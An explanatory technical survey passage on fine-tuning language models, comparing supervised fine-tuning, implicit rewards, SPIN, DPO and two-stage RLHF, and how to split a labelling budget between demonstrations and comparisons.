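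The theory gives a reason to try smaller steps, but the result is weak evidence for the theory, because anyone who suspected SFT was overfitting would have tried the same thing. A more specific test used losses that keep the base model in the gradient. With the χ² version, Mistral scored slightly lower after SFT (6.2% versus 6.7%) but higher after DPO (23.1% versus 21.5%), so a better SFT score doesn't guarantee a better final model.

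Two objectives can also conflict within the same space. When Wang and colleagues alternated SFT and DPO over four rounds, the win rate reached 13.3% after the third round of DPO and fell to 5.1% after the next round of SFT.

### Reading out a reward for each token

If we use ln π_SFT(a | s) as the reward, as the token equation suggests, the policy learns to stop early. A log-probability is never positive, so each extra token lowers the total reward unless its probability is 1. If every token has a probability of 0.5, ten tokens give a total of −6.9, while three give −2.1.

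*Beyond Imitation* therefore subtracts the log-probability under an earlier checkpoint, saved halfway through SFT:

r̂(s, a) = ln π_SFT(a | s) − ln π_half(a | s)

If the second half of SFT raised a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.6, the token's reward is 0.41. If it lowered the probability from 0.05 to 0.02, the reward is −0.92. This reward is DPO's implicit reward at β = 1, with the halfway checkpoint as the reference model.

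The paper illustrates the reward with a word problem. Eliza earns $10 an hour for her first 40 hours and 1.2 times that for overtime, and she works 45 hours. The correct answer adds $400 for regular hours and 5 × 1.2 × $10 = $60 for overtime to get $460. The researchers created a wrong answer by changing 1.2 to 2.2 in the calculation, which gives $110 for overtime and a total of $510. They then scored both answers with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and its halfway checkpoint.

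The first "2" of "2.2" received a low reward, while most other tokens scored about the same as in the correct answer. The wrong total also scored lower than the right one, even though it followed correctly from the mistaken step. The "5" for overtime hours received a fairly high reward, although 5 does not appear in the question and the answer does not include the subtraction that produces it.

A single score for the whole answer can't provide this kind of detail. But the altered answer had just stated that overtime pays 1.2 times the regular rate, so "2.2" was a contradiction. A model could assign the token a low probability just because it didn't match the earlier number. One edited answer can't show whether the reward would also detect a mistake that reads naturally.

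### Dense-Path REINFORCE

*Beyond Imitation* uses these rewards in a method called Dense-Path REINFORCE. The SFT model writes new answers to the prompts it was fine-tuned on, and each token receives the reward r̂. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, then raises or lowers each token's probability according to the total reward from that token to the end of the answer.

The researchers fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 examples from Open-Orca, a dataset of answers written largely by other language models. They then applied the method and asked GPT-4o to compare the results with the SFT models' answers. The table shows win rates against SFT, where 50% would mean no improvement:

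| Model | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | LIMA prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.6% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 57.3% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.0% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 58.9% | 66.8% |

Scores on MT-Bench, which rates conversations from 1 to 10, rose by 0.2 to 0.5. Giving the same total reward only at the end of each answer worked less well, by 0.6 to 5.8 points on three of the models, but on Mistral the end-only version lost to SFT on all three sets of prompts.

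Removing the halfway checkpoint hurt performance more. With ln π_SFT alone as the reward, the trained policy lost to SFT in 11 of the 12 comparisons. This is awkward for the theory, because the equivalence with inverse reinforcement learning gives ln π_SFT as the reward, while the checkpoint was added to fix a practical problem.

It may also replace one length bias with another. At the start of training, the SFT model writes the answers, so the average of r̂ at each step is KL(π_SFT‖π_half), which is never negative. Each extra token therefore raises the expected reward or leaves it unchanged. The GPT-4o win rates have no correction for length, so longer answers could account for some of the improvement.

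### Setting demonstrations against the model's own answers

Other methods create comparisons from demonstrations by treating the demonstrator's answer as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call their version SPIN:

1. The current model answers the prompts in the SFT dataset.
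2. A copy of the model trains with the DPO loss to prefer the demonstrations to these answers, using the current model as the reference.
3. The trained copy becomes the current model, and the process repeats.

Chen and colleagues give one example, a prompt about how commuters travel in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer about having no current data and suggests that buses have been most popular. The SFT model's response gives made-up percentages, including 55% for cars. After one round of SPIN, the response includes a similar disclaimer and describes the options without percentages.

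If the network can represent the result and training is perfect, each round produces

π_next(y) ∝ π(y) × ( p(y) / π(y) )^(1/λ),

where λ plays the role of β in DPO. At λ = 1, a model that answers "yes" 50% of the time moves straight to the demonstrators' 70%. At λ = 2, it moves to 60% and then to 65%. At λ = 0.5 it overshoots to 84%, returns to 50% and keeps alternating. Training can stop only when the model matches the demonstrators, which is also where SFT would stop. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how good the model can become.

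SPIN improved a 7-billion-parameter model that had already been through SFT on UltraChat, a dataset whose answers came from an OpenAI model. SPIN reused 50,000 of the same prompts. The model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over four rounds, while further passes of SFT added less than one point. The models from the first two rounds roughly matched or beat a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4.

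*Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* derives a similar method from the two-player game and shows that SPIN is a special case of it. The method generates fresh answers more often than SPIN, but on the same 7-billion-parameter model its best average score was 61.03, against 61.02 for two rounds of SPIN. The paper also describes a version that trains a separate reward model to score demonstrations above the policy's answers and then optimises the policy against that reward model.

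*InverseRLignment* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's answers. If D is the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration, the reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). An answer that demonstrators write twice as often as the policy gets a reward of ln 2, or 0.69. Once the policy matches the demonstrators, the best classifier gives every answer D = ½, so every reward is zero. The reward therefore measures the remaining difference between the policy and the demonstrators, and it carries no information about quality once they match.

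### Rewards inside existing models

The same reasoning applies to models that others have already trained. *Beyond Imitation* cites *Generalist Reward Models* (2025), which extracts rewards for whole sentences, often from instruction-tuned models, and studies how well those rewards carry over to other domains.

Wang and colleagues look for value estimates in a model's *logits*, the raw scores it converts into token probabilities. Under their theory, the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits estimates the implicit reward still to come. They fine-tuned Llama-3 on four separate parts of a dataset and used each model's logits to rank the steps in solutions to math problems. The four models' rankings agreed almost perfectly with each other, and their agreement with the rankings from two other chat models was weaker but still positive.

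However, adding 5 to every logit raises this estimate by 5 without changing any probability, so training on probabilities can't determine the estimate's level. Wang and colleagues have to assume that these shifts vary less between states than the true values do. They take the agreement between models as support for this assumption, but models with a common origin would agree about many properties of a text besides its quality.

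### The triviality objection

Any policy that gives every answer a nonzero probability is the best policy for some reward. If r(y) = ln π(y), then e^(r(y)) = π(y), Z is 1, and the best policy for r is π itself. Swamy and colleagues use this correspondence between policies and rewards in their proofs. It holds for an untrained network or a model trained on spam as well as for a fine-tuned assistant.

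The equivalence between SFT and inverse reinforcement learning is therefore true, but it doesn't show that the recovered reward is what the demonstrators valued. For example, SFT on the demonstrations of the customer-service writer from the previous section would recover a reward that favours opening with an apology, which is only the writer's habit. Wang and colleagues' shared space doesn't show that the reward is what the demonstrators valued either, since it contains every policy that gives some probability to everything the base model can write.

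*Beyond Imitation* guarantees that optimising r̂ improves the "true" reward r if r̂ rises by more than 2H times the largest error on any token, where H is the maximum answer length. For a maximum length of 500 tokens and an error of 0.01, r̂ has to rise by more than 10. But r here is the reward that explains the demonstrations, so the guarantee would hold for the apology habit too.

Researchers have to check a recovered reward against something other than the demonstrations to show that it reflects people's preferences. *Getting More Juice Out of the SFT Data* uses Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons for this check. The researchers trained models only on the chosen answers, then measured which answer in each held-out pair the models gave a higher probability. The SFT model favoured the rejected answers on average, while both inverse methods favoured the chosen ones. This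 is better evidence than the equivalence, but preferences had already influenced the data because the demonstrations were answers that had won comparisons. In the main experiment with the separate reward model, an existing preference model also selected the 10,000 best demonstrations and later graded the results.

In a related check, Wang and colleagues found that SFT checkpoints whose implicit rewards agreed better with annotated comparisons also tended to score better on AlpacaEval 2. This suggests the implicit reward can reflect something people value when the demonstrations are good.

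### Where the gains come from

Swamy and colleagues show that a simplified version of SPIN is SFT with extra noise. Suppose the loss is linear, so that training raises the log-probability of each demonstration and lowers that of a fresh sample from the current model by the same amount. The expected gradient is

Σ p(y) ∇ln π(y) − Σ π(y) ∇ln π(y).

The first sum is the SFT gradient. In the second, π(y) ∇ln π(y) equals ∇π(y), so the sum is the gradient of Σ π(y). Probabilities add up to 1, so this gradient is zero, and the model's own answers contribute nothing on average. The reference model's log-probability also drops out because it doesn't depend on the parameters being trained.

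The actual SPIN algorithm differs in two ways. It samples answers from the model at the start of the round, so they go out of date as the model trains. With a linear loss, this would be a serious problem. In the yes-or-no example, if a single logit controls the probability of "yes", SFT pushes that logit by 0.7 − π("yes"), which shrinks to zero at 70%. With old samples from a model that answered "yes" half the time, the push stays at 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2, so the probability of "yes" passes 70% and keeps rising.

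This is why Chen and colleagues use the logistic loss from DPO, which reduces a pair's weight in the gradient as the model learns to separate its two responses. At the start of each round, every pair still has the same weight, and the expected gradient is the SFT gradient multiplied by λ/2. Any systematic advantage over SFT must therefore come later in the round, as the pair weights change and the samples no longer match the current model, or from differences in step size and overfitting. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the SFT learning rate can affect later win rates, so a fair comparison needs a carefully tuned SFT baseline.

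The improvement of Dense-Path REINFORCE over SFT needs a different explanation. Optimising ln π_SFT with the original game's entropy bonus would return the SFT model, so the improvement must come from what the method changes. One possibility is that dropping the bonus concentrates the policy on its most likely answers, much like sampling at a lower temperature. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the method still beat SFT on the LIMA prompts as the sampling temperature of both models varied.

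Subtracting the halfway checkpoint also pushes the policy further in the direction SFT was already moving it. Suppose the second half of SFT raised a token's probability from 40% to 60% against a single alternative. With a KL penalty from the SFT model and β = 1, the best policy for r̂ would raise it to 77%. The experiments used a penalty weight of only 0.00001, which allows much larger changes. This helps if the second half of SFT was still correcting mistakes, but if it was mainly teaching the model the demonstrators' habits, the policy will exaggerate those habits.

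## When to collect comparisons and when more demonstrations

A model can learn from comparisons which of the demonstrators' habits to drop, which it can't learn from demonstrations alone. But labelers who spend time judging answers have less time to write them, so a developer with a fixed budget has to decide how many comparisons and demonstrations to buy.

### What each kind of data can teach

Demonstrations are better at introducing behaviour that the model rarely produces. Suppose a pretrained model works through a maths problem step by step in only one answer in a thousand. If judges compare 100 pairs of its answers, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 answers shows any working, so the judges would have no step-by-step answer to prefer. A single written solution gives the model an example to imitate. Demonstrations also rule out most bad behaviour with little effort, because raising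 the probability of a good answer lowers the probability of the gibberish, insults and advertisements that a pretrained model might otherwise write.

Comparisons are better at removing faults that the demonstrators share. Suppose one in five demonstrations contains an invented fact. SFT trains the model to reproduce that rate, and more demonstrations from the same writers only bring the model closer to it. Suppose also that judges prefer an accurate answer to one with an invented fact 90% of the time. By the formulas for RLHF with β = 1, the odds of an accurate answer rise ninefold, from 4:1 to 36:1, and the share of answers with an invented fact falls from 20% to 2.7%.

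The resulting policy is better than the average demonstrator, but it may only do consistently what the best demonstrators already did. To surpass them, judges have to recognise good answers they couldn't have written, or the learned reward has to extrapolate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes two methods that extrapolate. T-REX learns a reward from demonstrations that someone has roughly ranked. D-REX produces the ranking automatically by adding noise to a cloned policy, on the assumption that more noise means worse behaviour. If noise makes a car's driving jerkier, the learned reward will favour smoothness, and training can make the car drive more smoothly than any demonstrator did. Extrapolation works only if the trend continues beyond the data. If noise also slows the car down, the reward may favour speeds well above what is safe.

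### Games and simulated robots

Christiano and colleagues used no demonstrations. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to nearly match reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The agent learned something in most of them, but with human judges it never got past the first level of Q\*bert. The comparisons were cheap, since 5,000 of them took about five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing in the same run.

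The timing of the comparisons mattered as well as their number. When the researchers collected them all at the start, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies. Comparisons therefore have to be spread throughout training so that the judges can see the policy's new behavior.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added demonstrations to this method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). An expert game tester recorded play in nine Atari games. The agent first imitated the recordings, then trained against a reward model fitted to up to 6,800 comparisons. In most runs, a program replaced the human judge and picked the clip with the higher game score.

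Comparisons plus demonstrations beat imitation alone in every game except Private Eye, and in seven of the nine games about 1,000 comparisons were enough. Demonstrations helped more when good play was hard to find by chance. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, which require long and precise exploration, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations worked better than 6,800 without. In most of the other games, demonstrations made little difference. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

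A few demonstrations provided most of the benefit. One-fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as the full set. In Enduro, a racing game that the tester played rather badly, the demonstrations made the agent worse. The agent still surpassed the tester in both Enduro and Pong, which perfect imitation could not have done.

Most of these numbers come from using a program as an ideal judge. Real people did about as well as the program in most games and better in Beamrider, but clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. They tended to favour clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting reward trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

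### Summaries and chat assistants

Work on summarizing Reddit posts provided the first strong evidence that comparisons could make a large language model outperform its demonstrations. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, started with SFT on about 117,000 summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They then collected about 65,000 comparisons and used them for RLHF. Labelers preferred the SFT model's summary to the user's own 43% of the time, and preferred the summary from an RLHF model one-tenth the size 61% of the time.

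Correcting for the RLHF models' longer summaries lowered their win rates by about 5 points, though the larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, still won about 65% of the time. Length also explained about a third of its lead over an SFT model of the same size. But when labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7, they gave that RLHF model the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the SFT model and 23% for the Reddit users. The RLHF model also transferred to news, where it nearly matched a model fine-tuned on news summaries without having seen any itself. SFT on Reddit alone transferred much less well.

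However, the experiment changed both the type of data and the people who produced it. The demonstrators were Reddit users summarising their own posts for free, while the judges were paid contractors. The researchers trained and monitored the contractors and answered their questions. A fairer test would have spent the same thousands of labeler hours on careful demonstrations, but Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that they could not afford this. Adding comparisons also improved the reward model slowly, with each doubling between 8,000 and 64,000 making it about 1.1% more accurate.

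InstructGPT comes closer to a fair test because paid labelers wrote many of its demonstrations. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers still preferred the RLHF models to SFT models of the same size, but the RLHF models were trained on the labelers' rankings as well as all the demonstrations. The result shows that adding comparisons to a fixed set of demonstrations helps, but not whether spending the same money on more demonstrations would have helped more.

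The best-known argument for demonstrations comes from LIMA, a model that Meta researchers described in 2023. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no comparisons. People rated LIMA's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's 43% of the time, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, 65% of the time. The researchers concluded that a model learns almost everything in pretraining and needs only a few examples to learn how to present it. The experiment supports choosing demonstrations carefully over collecting many of them. It is weaker evidence about comparisons, since the models had different pretraining and nobody tested whether preference training would have improved LIMA.

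### Splitting a fixed budget

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested different splits of training examples between SFT and DPO. They fixed the total number of examples at values from 100 to 20,000 and varied the share used for SFT from none to all. More than 1,000 training runs covered summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and grade-school maths, mainly with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

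With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone worked best. As the number of examples grew, the best share of preference data rose, often to about three-quarters. A good split could make up for having less data. On every task except instruction following, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three-quarters used for SFT.

Leaving out SFT entirely hurt results, especially on maths. When the researchers used all 10,000 examples for DPO, the model showed some working but rarely followed the required format, and its accuracy hardly improved. Moving as little as a tenth of the examples to SFT improved results by 15–20% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Raghavendra and colleagues attribute this to the reference model. The pretrained model often answered with a single word or phrase even when told to show its steps, so DPO penalised the step-by-step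 format as a large departure from that model. A little SFT produced a reference model that already used the format. Lowering β helped DPO slightly when there was no SFT, which is consistent with this explanation. But even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone on maths.

Counting examples assumes that demonstrations and comparisons cost the same, and published figures vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build reward models from carefully selected comparisons, gives a time of 10 seconds to 5 minutes for each human judgement. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates a higher price, based on an earlier project's payments to crowdworkers.

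| Source of the estimate | Who does the work | One demonstration | One comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | People judging game clips | – | $0.007 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, from earlier studies | People, text | $0.50–1.00 | $0.67 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | People, text | – | $0.10–0.70 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | People, text | – | $1.30 |
| Raghavendra and colleagues | GPT-4o, maths | $0.0023 | $0.0011 |
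| Banerjee and colleagues | Open-weight models, text | – | $0.01–0.02 |

By these figures, judging text costs about as much as writing it, or perhaps half as much. The large saving in the Atari experiments came from using clips that a person could judge in a few seconds. Raghavendra and colleagues reran their analysis with demonstrations costing from ten times as much as a comparison to a fifth as much. After some initial SFT, it was still best to spend most of the money on comparisons, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper.

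The study's result may not apply to comparisons of a model's own answers. Every DPO example contained two answers from a stored dataset that the model hadn't written, so the preference data could also teach some of what demonstrations teach. The study didn't test a separate reward model, which could have scored new answers, or any model above 10 billion parameters.

Who makes the comparisons can matter more than how many demonstrations accompany them. Banerjee and colleagues spent equal amounts on human and AI-labelled preference data, then trained three models with SFT on the winning answers and DPO on the pairs. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 AI-labelled ones. Most of the improvement from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars, and then performance levelled off. Human data became competitive on helpfulness only at $13,000, where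 it beat the best AI-labelled result for two of the three models, and it never became competitive on summarisation.

Training on a small amount of human data could even make a model worse. Qwen2.5-7B's summaries beat the human-preferred reference 41% of the time before training, but only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. It took about 6,000 comparisons to get back to 41%. When $13,000 was split between human and AI-labelled data, Llama's summaries won 52–56% of the time, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with the best AI-labelled dataset.

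The win rates come from a language model, which may favour the same kinds of output as the language model that labelled the data. Two authors checked 50 of its judgments on each task and agreed with 66–78% of them, about as often as they agreed with each other. The price of human labour also matters a lot. At the lowest price in the table for human comparisons of text, 10,000 would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. But buying more comparisons without checking them is a poor use of the savings. *Skywork-Reward-V2* added 12 million unfiltered pairs to a small initial set and gained almost nothing, while adding carefully selected pairs steadily improved results.

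### Using demonstrations as a reward

A developer with plenty of demonstrations and no judges can turn the demonstrations into a reward. In *RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025), the model writes eight answers to each prompt and gets a reward for each based on how closely it resembles the demonstration. An encoder network converts both texts into vectors, and the reward is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The model can therefore choose its own words if the meaning stays close, while SFT trains it toward the demonstrator's exact words. Like on-policy distillation, the method trains the model on text it wrote itself.

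With 100,000 demonstrations from the Infinity dataset, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of AlpacaEval comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after SFT followed by RLSR. Some of RLSR's advantage may come from harming the model's existing abilities less. With a different dataset, SFT lowered the same model's GSM8K score from 81.5% to 73.5%, while RLSR raised it to 83.2%. But SFT used ten times RLSR's learning rate, and *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* suggests that a lower SFT rate can itself improve the final model. RLSR also needs more computation, because the model has to generate and score eight answers for every demonstration.

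In RLSR, an exact copy of the demonstration gets the highest possible reward, so an answer can't score higher by being better than the demonstration. RLSR may also miss small but important errors. A judge or a checker would reject a worked solution with one wrong digit, but its vector can be almost the same as the correct solution's.

### Searching near the demonstrator

Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi (2025), in *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, analyse mathematically how many comparisons a set of demonstrations can save. Their algorithm, BRIDGE, works as follows:

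1. It clones the demonstrator and estimates from the same data how the environment responds to each action.
2. It keeps only policies whose runs resemble the clone's. The measure of resemblance is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With n demonstrations, the permitted distance shrinks roughly as 1/√n.
3. It repeatedly picks two of the remaining policies whose comparison would be most informative, and a judge compares a run from each. Policies that the comparisons show to be worse drop out.

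The analysis measures *regret*. In each round, this is the best policy's score minus the average score of the two policies on trial, and the total adds up all T rounds. (Knox and colleagues use the same word for the shortfall of a single clip.) Ignoring constants and some logarithmic factors, the total is at most

√T × √ln(1 + T/n) + √(T / (nγ)),

where γ is the lowest probability of any step that the demonstrator ever takes, counting both the situation and the action. With T = 100 and γ = 0.01, the bound is about 18 for 100 demonstrations and about 2 for 10,000. Once n is much larger than T, quadrupling the demonstrations halves the bound.

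The theory assumes that the demonstrator already follows the best policy, so with unlimited demonstrations the clone becomes optimal, regret vanishes, and comparisons cannot improve the policy further. The theorem therefore covers comparisons that make up for having too few demonstrations, but not those that correct bad ones. If the demonstrator has a serious fault, step 2 may discard every policy that lacks that fault, and later comparisons cannot recover those policies.

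BRIDGE also assumes that judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the score is a weighted sum of features the designer already knows. The proof covers a finite number of states, and the permitted distance grows with that number. A language model has a state for every possible partial text, so the permitted distance would be too large for the guarantee to be useful.

Macuglia and colleagues tested the algorithm on a toy problem with five states, a 4 × 4 grid, a simulated robot arm and a simulated four-legged walker, using between 2 and 30 demonstrations. A program supplied the preferences from the true reward. BRIDGE had lower regret than both cloning alone and comparisons alone in all four. In a separate test on the grid, they measured the share of policies that remained after step 2 when some of the demonstrator's actions were replaced at random:

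| Demonstrations | No random actions | 10% random | 20% random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 80 | 28.9% | 66.3% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 8.0% | 65.6% | 95.4% |

Eighty clean demonstrations narrowed the search far more than 1,000 demonstrations in which a tenth of the actions were random. But the percentages can't come from the distance limit in the theorem. For this grid and 1,000 demonstrations, that limit is more than 30, and no Hellinger distance exceeds 1, so the limit would keep every policy. The experiments must have used a much smaller one, so they support searching near the demonstrator more than they support the theorem's bound.

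### Choosing what to collect

- For a small model with a budget of fewer than about 1,000 examples, spend it on good demonstrations. LIMA suggests that a large model can also go a long way on that number.
- Write more demonstrations if the model almost never produces the behaviour or format you want. Comparisons alone failed for this reason in Montezuma's Revenge and did little for grade-school maths.
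- Once the model sometimes gives good answers, move most of the budget to comparisons. Three-quarters is a reasonable starting point for small models trained with DPO, but there is no equally direct test for large ones.
- If the demonstrators share a fault, pay for comparisons or find better demonstrators. More recordings of the same Enduro player would not have produced a better driver.
- Time a few judgements before committing. Comparisons are a bargain when judging takes seconds, but much less so when a judge has to check a long answer line by line.
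- With only a few hundred dollars for preference data, try AI labels first and have people check a sample. Save some human judgements for answers that the model writes later in training.

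## Fitting a separate reward model or fitting the policy directly

With a set of comparisons, a developer can fit the policy directly, as in DPO, or fit a reward model first and use its scores to train the policy on new answers. Swamy and colleagues cite academic, industry and open-source results in which two-stage training beat purely offline methods such as DPO. This is surprising because the reward model learns about people's preferences only from the comparisons, so fitting it can lose information but can't add any. The policy's new answers don't add any either, because no person judges them.

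### When both routes lead to the same policy

Swamy and colleagues' theorem that DPO and RLHF reach the same policy is simplest with no reference model and an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. It then makes two main assumptions:

- The reward network and the policy network match, meaning that any scores the reward network can give are the log-probabilities of some policy the policy network can represent, and the reverse.
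- Training finds the best possible fit at every stage.

We can fit the policy directly by using the log-probability of each answer as its score in the Bradley–Terry loss. Fitting a separate reward model minimises the same loss on the same comparisons, over the same set of possible scores, so it gives the same scores, r(y) = ln π(y), where π is the directly fitted policy. The best policy for this reward is π itself, so training a policy on the reward in a second stage gives the same result.

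The result holds for any number of comparisons. If they are few and poorly chosen, both methods produce the same bad policy. The version with a reference model also assumes that the policy network can represent the best policy exactly. If two-stage training does better in practice, at least one of the result's assumptions must fail.

### A controlled comparison

Swamy and colleagues compared the two routes by training open language models from the Pythia series, with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. They used the data that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. Both routes started from the same SFT model and used the same comparisons, about 93,000 in the full dataset. The reward model also started from that SFT model.

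Both routes also used the same optimiser, DPO. In the two-stage version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new comparison for DPO to train on. Policy training therefore differed only in which pairs of summaries it used.

GPT-4o judged the results on 600 posts, with each training run repeated over three random seeds. Two-stage training had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than direct training, and the gap stayed about the same with only a fraction of the comparisons. A round of training with the reward model also improved a policy already trained with DPO, and helped it more than a second pass of DPO over the original data. The extra round also raised the policy's score on a training objective that doesn't involve GPT-4o, so the improvement doesn't just reflect GPT-4o's preferences.

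### Five explanations that fall short

Swamy and colleagues considered five explanations for the gap before proposing their own.

**Fresh answers are more useful to train on.** One objection is that fresh answers contain no new information about people, because their labels come from a reward model fitted to the old comparisons. In principle, one could calculate the best policy for that reward model without sampling anything. But a real training algorithm can't do that calculation, so fresh answers may still be useful to it.

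DPO fails to keep the policy near the reference model. Earlier studies added an explicit KL penalty, which closed only part of the gap. SimPO, which has no reference model, performs well on several benchmarks.

When the researchers nearly tripled the number of posts for which the policy wrote summaries, the win rate barely changed. This is evidence against the hypothesis that extra samples make the optimisation easier even if they add no new information.

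**Reward models make better use of varied data.** Swamy and colleagues tested this with a narrow dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. An extra round with the reward model still improved the DPO policy, but two-stage training that started from the SFT model only matched DPO. They call this unsurprising, because the reward model was just relabelling the same kind of summaries. The result still poses a problem for them, because two-stage training lost its usual advantage once DPO's stored pairs came from the model it was training. They also didn't compare the extra round with a second pass of DPO in this test.

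**Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers.** The researchers confirmed this by comparing an ordinary reward model with a policy's log-probabilities and with DPO's implicit reward. The ordinary reward model was best at picking winners from sets of new summaries, and DPO's implicit reward was worst. The ranking was the same on held-out comparisons of the familiar kind, so better generalisation to unfamiliar answers does not explain why a separate reward model learns better from the same data.

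### Judging may be simpler than producing

Their own explanation is that judging text well often takes a simpler function than writing it well. In a maze, we can judge a route by checking that it reaches the goal without crossing a wall. To walk the maze, we need to know which way to turn at every junction. A few varied comparisons may be enough to teach the rule for judging, but learning the turns directly takes comparisons that cover every junction.

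Large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from less data than complicated ones, even when they could represent both. Fitting a reward model therefore tends to produce a simple reward function, and reinforcement learning then only has to consider policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO searches all the policies the network can represent. Swamy and colleagues prove that direct fitting would give the same result as the two-stage route if it were restricted to the smaller set of policies, again assuming that the networks can represent the solutions. The only practical way they know to impose this restriction is to fit the reward model first.

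This is consistent with the theorem that each policy has a matching reward and vice versa, because the conversion is much harder in one direction. Computing the implicit reward from a policy takes only a logarithm. Deriving a policy from a reward requires working out, for every possible next token, how good the answers that could follow it are. Reinforcement learning does this in the second stage, while DPO has to learn the results from the comparisons.

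Other theoretical work suggests that learning to judge can take less data than learning to imitate. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on scoring a policy's proposed actions, cites a theorem about learning from experts who solve problems in different ways. With n examples, the shortfall of a policy that imitates the experts shrinks no faster than 1/√n, while the error of a learned judge shrinks roughly as 1/n. A hundred times as much data would cut the policy's shortfall by a factor of at most 10 and the judge's error by a factor of about 100.

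Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, compares finding the best answer with recovering the whole KL-penalised policy. To reduce the expected loss to ε, finding the best answer takes a number of comparisons proportional to ln(1/ε), while earlier guarantees for recovering the whole policy require a number proportional to 1/ε. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 would double the number of comparisons for the best answer and multiply it by 100 for the whole policy. The proof assumes that the model can learn the true reward and that the best answer is always better than the rest by a clear margin. The result helps explain why reward models are good at choosing among samples, but not why DPO should do worse, because Kang extends the online version of the result to DPO.

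### Tests of the explanation

Swamy and colleagues found that a reward model much smaller than the policy was about as good at picking the best of N summaries as one the same size as the policy, and that a larger one was no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't take much capacity. They then looked for tasks on which judging should be no easier than producing. Their explanation predicts that the reward model won't help on these tasks.

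In one test, they limited summaries to two words, so that producing one involves almost no planning. An extra round with the reward model then improved the win rate by about 1 point at most. In the other, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a metric that measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with one written by a person. To score summaries by this metric, a model effectively has to infer the person's summary, which it could then output as its own. Here the reward model gave no improvement, but a second pass of DPO gave a slight one, so the policy could still improve.

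Both results fit the prediction, but they have other possible explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so stored comparisons cover a larger share of them. The researchers also sampled at a low temperature, which may have left the reward model with few distinct two-word summaries to choose from. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had to predict what the person had written, and an inaccurate one won't help the policy, whichever theory is right.

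The explanation would be doubtful if two-stage training won by its usual margin on a task where judging an output is clearly as hard as producing one. Swamy and colleagues also expect the gap to grow on tasks that need longer planning, such as multi-turn conversations, and to vanish with unlimited comparisons. The last prediction is hard to test. The gap showed no sign of shrinking at any dataset size they tried. They attribute this to summarisation needing far more data than they had, but the same explanation could be given for any gap that persists. Measuring directly how complicated the learned rewards and policies are would be more convincing, and they suggest looking for such a measure inside the networks.

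### Gaps in the data and limits of the networks

Another explanation for DPO's weakness concerns *coverage*, which is how well the stored answers represent what a policy might write. For a policy π and stored answers with distribution μ, the coverage measure is the average of π(y)/μ(y) over π's own answers. If one kind of answer makes up 0.1% of the data, a policy that always gives that kind has a value of 1,000. Raheja and Pochhi report a theorem from earlier work that offline methods such as DPO need this value to be bounded for every policy, including bad ones, while online reinforcement learning needs it to be bounded only for the best policy.

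In the earlier three-answer example, comparisons of A with C did not stop DPO from raising the probability of B. In two-stage training, the KL penalty applies to every response the policy generates, so it discourages a large increase in B even if B was absent from the reward model's training data. The hybrid method HyPO adds this penalty to DPO by measuring the KL divergence on fresh samples from the policy.

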